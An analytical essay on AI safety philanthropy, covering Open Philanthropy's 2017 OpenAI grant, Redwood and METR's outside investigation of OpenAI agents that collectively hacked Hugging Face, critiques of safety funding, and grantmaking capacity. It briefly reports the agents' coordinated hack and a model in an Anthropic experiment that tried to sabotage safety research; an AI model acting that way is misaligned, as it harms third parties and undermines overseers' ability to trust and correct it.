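Dewey admitted that nobody could check directly whether this work reduced the risk, because with the future of civilisation "you don't really get to run several experiments". Open Philanthropy planned to track how fast the field grew and use that to help judge which grants were working. Growth can be measured, but a field can grow without making anyone safer, and a funder that judges itself by the number of researchers has a reason to keep recruiting them whatever they achieve. The plan also worked better for technical research than for policy, where Dewey said Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build a field.

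He described the worst outcome for technical field-building as discovering that the problems were easier than expected, which "seems pretty good". He left out worse outcomes, such as safety researchers helping companies build more powerful systems or becoming too close to those companies to criticise them. Open Philanthropy had taken on both risks a few months earlier, with a much larger grant.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

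In March 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit that had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder instead proposed a partnership in which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as OpenAI chose. Karnofsky would join the board, visit the office about once a week and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

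Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence at OpenAI. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a relationship that would be useful in many situations to funding any one line of research. This was a reasonable response to a vague scenario, because a donor who can't predict what will go wrong can still try to have influence when it does.

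The prediction about OpenAI's importance was right, but there is little evidence of the influence on which the grant's justification depended. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had gone over the history with Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that one director's effect on a board is very hard to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days after staff and investors revolted, so even a majority of the seats gave limited control.

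OpenAI would almost certainly have existed without the grant. The same participant thought that it would have raised money sooner, and so created its profit-making arm before 2019, or that its first backers would have given more. Another participant was less sure that it would have succeeded, and compared its research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. If OpenAI could already afford n draws, the extra $30 million raised its chance of success by

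0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

This is 9.5 percentage points if OpenAI had $100 million and about 0.001 if it had $1 billion. Its founders had announced pledges of up to $1 billion, though pledges are not cash in hand. The participant who had gone over the history with Karnofsky had also been on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab. This participant rejected the comparison because investors in Vicarious had paid for small milestones and a good story, without waiting for a breakthrough. On balance, the grant probably made little difference to OpenAI's finances, so it deserves little blame for the company's growth.

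The grant may have mattered more to OpenAI's reputation than to its finances. Hoffman (2017) reasoned in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if OpenAI didn't much need the money, it was gaining an endorsement as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A young researcher worried about AI could easily have taken it as a sign that joining OpenAI was a good way to help. Asking whether OpenAI would have run out of money does not measure this effect.

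Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let outsiders take the conflict of interest into account, but it couldn't make Open Philanthropy's own view of the people it was backing more detached.

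Hits-based giving allows for expensive failures, so this one doesn't discredit the strategy. It does show that, besides correctly predicting which organisation will matter, a donor needs power that lasts after the organisation finds richer backers. Three years of funding couldn't provide that.

### Redwood Research and the OpenAI investigation

Redwood Research is a better example of what early money can do. It is a non-profit laboratory whose work includes "AI control", which means keeping an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators. Two are from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third is Ryan Greenblatt, whom Coefficient Giving describes as Redwood's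 chief scientist.

Independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had worked together towards goals that none of them could have achieved alone. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi complained that OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. Zvi thought the outside report was far more revealing.

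Without donors' money there would still have been an OpenAI report, and perhaps an outside one, since two of the three investigators came from METR. Redwood's funders can therefore claim part of the credit. They paid mainly for preparation. Six days is too short to learn how AI agents deceive people, so the work required someone who had studied the subject for years. No donor in 2015 could have predicted a hack of Hugging Face, but the same skills would have been useful in many other incidents. This fits Ord's advice to build flexible resources first and apply them when the danger becomes clearer.

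The investigation gave OpenAI, its rivals and governments a better description of what went wrong. Whether this lowers the chance of a catastrophe depends on how they use that information. The investigation needed OpenAI's permission, because Redwood and METR have no legal power to demand a company's records, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

### Whether safety money helped the companies

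In November 2026, several critics argued that safety funding has done harm. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacob Davis, Jacobin, 2026) makes the broadest case, arguing that AI safety fails two of effective altruists' own tests. Davis says it isn't tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI, and it isn't neglected, because Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded, has gone public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. Davis adds that much technical safety research has improved AI's performance without making it safe, and that the funding mostly supports a small community's conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

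The charge about performance is the most serious of these. One of Davis's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's behaviour and the ratings guide its training. Dewey praised early research on this method by OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017 as a very promising way to make AI do what people want. Developers later used it to turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions, which they sold as products. Dewey said Open Philanthropy had no direct role in that research, though it had just given OpenAI $30 million to spend as it liked.

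Such a method can still be worth having. Suppose that each extra year to prepare for transformative AI would remove 6% of the risk, or about 0.5% a month. A method that removes 1% of the risk would then do more good than harm if it brought transformative AI forward by one month, but not by three. Nobody knows the real numbers for human feedback. Companies needed some way to make their models follow instructions, so they would probably have developed something similar without safety researchers. That makes the researchers less responsible for any speed-up, but it also reduces the credit they can claim for the method.

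Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives this criticism some support. It says the company does safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house because the work has both a public benefit and "for-profit value". If a project improves products, companies have a reason to pay for it, and donors should ask why their money is needed. Redwood's investigation is easier to justify on this test, because OpenAI had little commercial reason to pay critics to examine its failures.

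In his point about neglectedness, Davis confuses spending on making AI more powerful with spending on making it safe. Investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect it to sell AI, and most of the money they provide will make AI more powerful. That could leave safety more neglected by comparison. A grant can also be useful even though nobody has a complete plan for safe AI, just as doctors could treat some cancers long before anyone could cure most of them.

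Jacobin also reports that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, of which about $490 million went to long-term and existential risks and only about $150 million to global health and development. But in 2026 Coefficient Giving is committing about as much to GiveWell's recommendations as to AI safety. The charge that the movement mostly funds itself is therefore wrong, though it is more convincing about AI safety alone, where funders, grantees and company staff often know one another. People in a small community may be reluctant to report that a friend's project failed.

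Other critics object to effective altruism's ties to AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to these companies and that others should lead the opposition to them. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, worries about the Anthropic employees sympathetic to effective altruism who became rich when the company went public on November 19.

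Coefficient Giving says that its goal is to make progress rather than move money, and that it turns down many good proposals. It also encourages people at leading AI companies to leave and start their own safety projects, with support from a new programme called Project Tailwind. If they do, fewer safety specialists would depend on an AI company for their salary, but founders who still hold shares in their old employer would keep a financial interest in its success.

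### How much more the field can use

Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons in September 2026 for expanding so quickly. First, many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, as does the funder's head of AI safety and biosecurity grants, who cites the progress of coding agents and the growth of AI companies' revenue. Second, the funder expects many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it argues that money is worth more to them today than in two years, when they may have to absorb a lot of funding at once. Ord made the same argument for early growth, but on a much longer timetable.

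Coefficient Giving now makes large grants more often and requires fewer people to approve a typical grant. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

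Fast decisions make sense if transformative AI is a few years away, but they leave less time to find out how a project could backfire. The large sums also make mistakes more serious. Resolution alone will receive more than five times what OpenAI received in 2017.

Staff time limits how much Coefficient Giving can spend. In a recruitment notice that spring, it estimated that a new grantmaker would direct at least $30 million in the first year and perhaps more than $100 million. At those rates, directing $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 grantmakers. If AI fortunes add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving's chief executive has projected, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, donors would need another 40 to 133 grantmakers to direct it. Yet Coefficient Giving had to extend the application deadline because too few people applied.

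One reader of the notice, who had sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this shortage hard to believe and named five organisations, including METR, that could each use another $10 million immediately. The reader asked why money was going unspent if a part-time grantmaker could find such organisations in a month or two. Coefficient Giving answered that some groups wanted other donors, that some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and that it lacked the staff to reconsider every grantee every few months. Its new staff would also spend much of their time working out which organisations were missing and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than reading applications.

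This is a plausible answer, but it shows that grantmakers aren't the only constraint. If the best existing groups have enough money, the next grant has to start something new, which is more likely to fail. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had seen signs of this earlier. His team was short of grantmakers, but when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

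### Money that rises and falls with AI companies

Much of the new money would come from the companies whose products donors want to make safer. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. If the foundation spent 5% of the stake's value each year, the minimum US law sets for most private foundations, it would give away $6.5 billion annually, more than three times what all donors combined may give to AI safety in 2026.

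So far the OpenAI Foundation has given much less. Most of its wealth is in shares that it hasn't sold, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called an early round of $40.5 million "embarrassingly small". AI safety will also have to share any future funding with other causes, because only one of the foundation's three main programmes, AI Resilience, is mainly about reducing AI's risks. Christiano, a specialist in misalignment, joined the board in September 2026, which puts him close to those funding decisions.

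In October 2026, Anthropic promised to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approve. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, growth to $2.25 trillion could bring the fund's holding to 7%, worth about $158 billion.

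This fund can't be counted as money for AI safety, because Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company. Anthropic says the fund might, for example, make large gifts to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, perhaps including workers who lose out because of AI. The company will own the fund outright and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. More of the money for safety may come from Anthropic's co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and from its staff. Olson reports that about half of the staff take part in a scheme that matches their donations.

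Some kinds of work are now more neglected than others. Companies have good reasons to pay for research that makes their products more reliable. Many new donors will probably support popular causes such as education and health, but few will want to pay for an investigation that could lower the value of their own shares. Outside scrutiny of AI companies could therefore stay neglected even if new donors give tens of billions of dollars.

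Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices. This has one advantage for donors. If AI progresses quickly, the shares should rise, so there will be more money for safety when the danger is greatest. If AI disappoints, there will be less money but also less need for it. But in the case that matters most, a serious accident, the shares might collapse just as investigators were needed.

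The effect on judgement is harder to see. A safety group that relies on Anthropic's shareholders can feel pressure without being threatened, because its staff know that recommending a delay to the next model could make their donors poorer. Open Philanthropy recognised a similar problem in 2017, when it said it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of a group's budget because the group might then answer mainly to its funder. Donors could reduce both problems by selling AI shares early and promising fixed sums for several years. A group that investigates AI companies also needs some donors with no stake in those companies.

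### The first $10 million and the next $1 billion

The case for the first $10 million doesn't automatically extend to the next $1 billion. Suppose the field spent about $10 million in 2015, which is probably generous, and that each doubling of its annual budget does about the same amount of good. The first $10 million then doubled the field. Now that donors may give $1.8 billion a year, another $10 million adds 0.008 of a doubling, and another $1 billion adds

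log₂(2.8/1.8) ≈ 0.64

On this assumption, $10 million in 2015 did more than $1 billion would do today. A donor who had instead invested the $10 million at 5% a year and spent the resulting $17 million in 2026 would have added only 0.014 of a doubling. Even if nine-tenths of the early money had missed its target, the rest would have added 0.14 of a doubling, ten times as much as waiting.

The table compares both sums with spending on bed nets, assuming nets save one life per $5,000 and counting only people alive today. The first column is the fraction of the extinction risk that one doubling removes. In the other columns, values above 1 mean AI safety does more good than bed nets.

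| Risk removed by one doubling | First $10 million, if the risk is 3% | First $10 million, if it is 0.38% | Next $1 billion, if it is 3% | Next $1 billion, if it is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 150 | 7.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 120 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 12 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first $10 million beats bed nets in every row, whether we use the AI experts' estimate of the risk or the superforecasters'. A donor in 2015 therefore needed only a reason to think that the work would help more than it harmed, not a precise threat model or an agreed probability. The next $1 billion clearly beats bed nets only if the risk is around 3% and doubling the funding removes much more than a thousandth of it, so a donor today has to know much more about both.

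The comparison favours early money partly because it assumes that doubling the field's funding achieved as much in 2015, when the field had produced little, as it does now that the field can test real systems. If people can use money better today because they understand the danger better, as Ord's nearsightedness argument implies, the figures in the right-hand columns are too low. Some projects also can't start small. Experiments on large models need expensive computing, and protecting hospitals against AI-assisted attacks costs money at every hospital. The table also leaves out the harm that badly spent money can do. A $10 million mistake in a tiny field could set its direction for years, and a $1 billion mistake could finance something dangerous.

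Donors now have another reason to consider waiting. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might save some money to spend on AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves itself. If AI cut the cost of a year's research from $300,000 to $3,000, the same donation would pay for a hundred times as much work. This is similar to Karnofsky's argument about better tools, but early versions of those tools now exist.

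A donor who saves everything for that moment assumes that it will last long enough to spend the money, that computing power will be for sale, and that the AI systems doing the research can be trusted. The last assumption is the weakest, because a misaligned system could sabotage the research meant to make it safe, as a model in one of Anthropic's experiments tried to do. Donors can't rely on AI systems' research until someone develops ways to check it, so it is better to fund work on those checks now than later, even for a donor who plans to save most of their remaining money.
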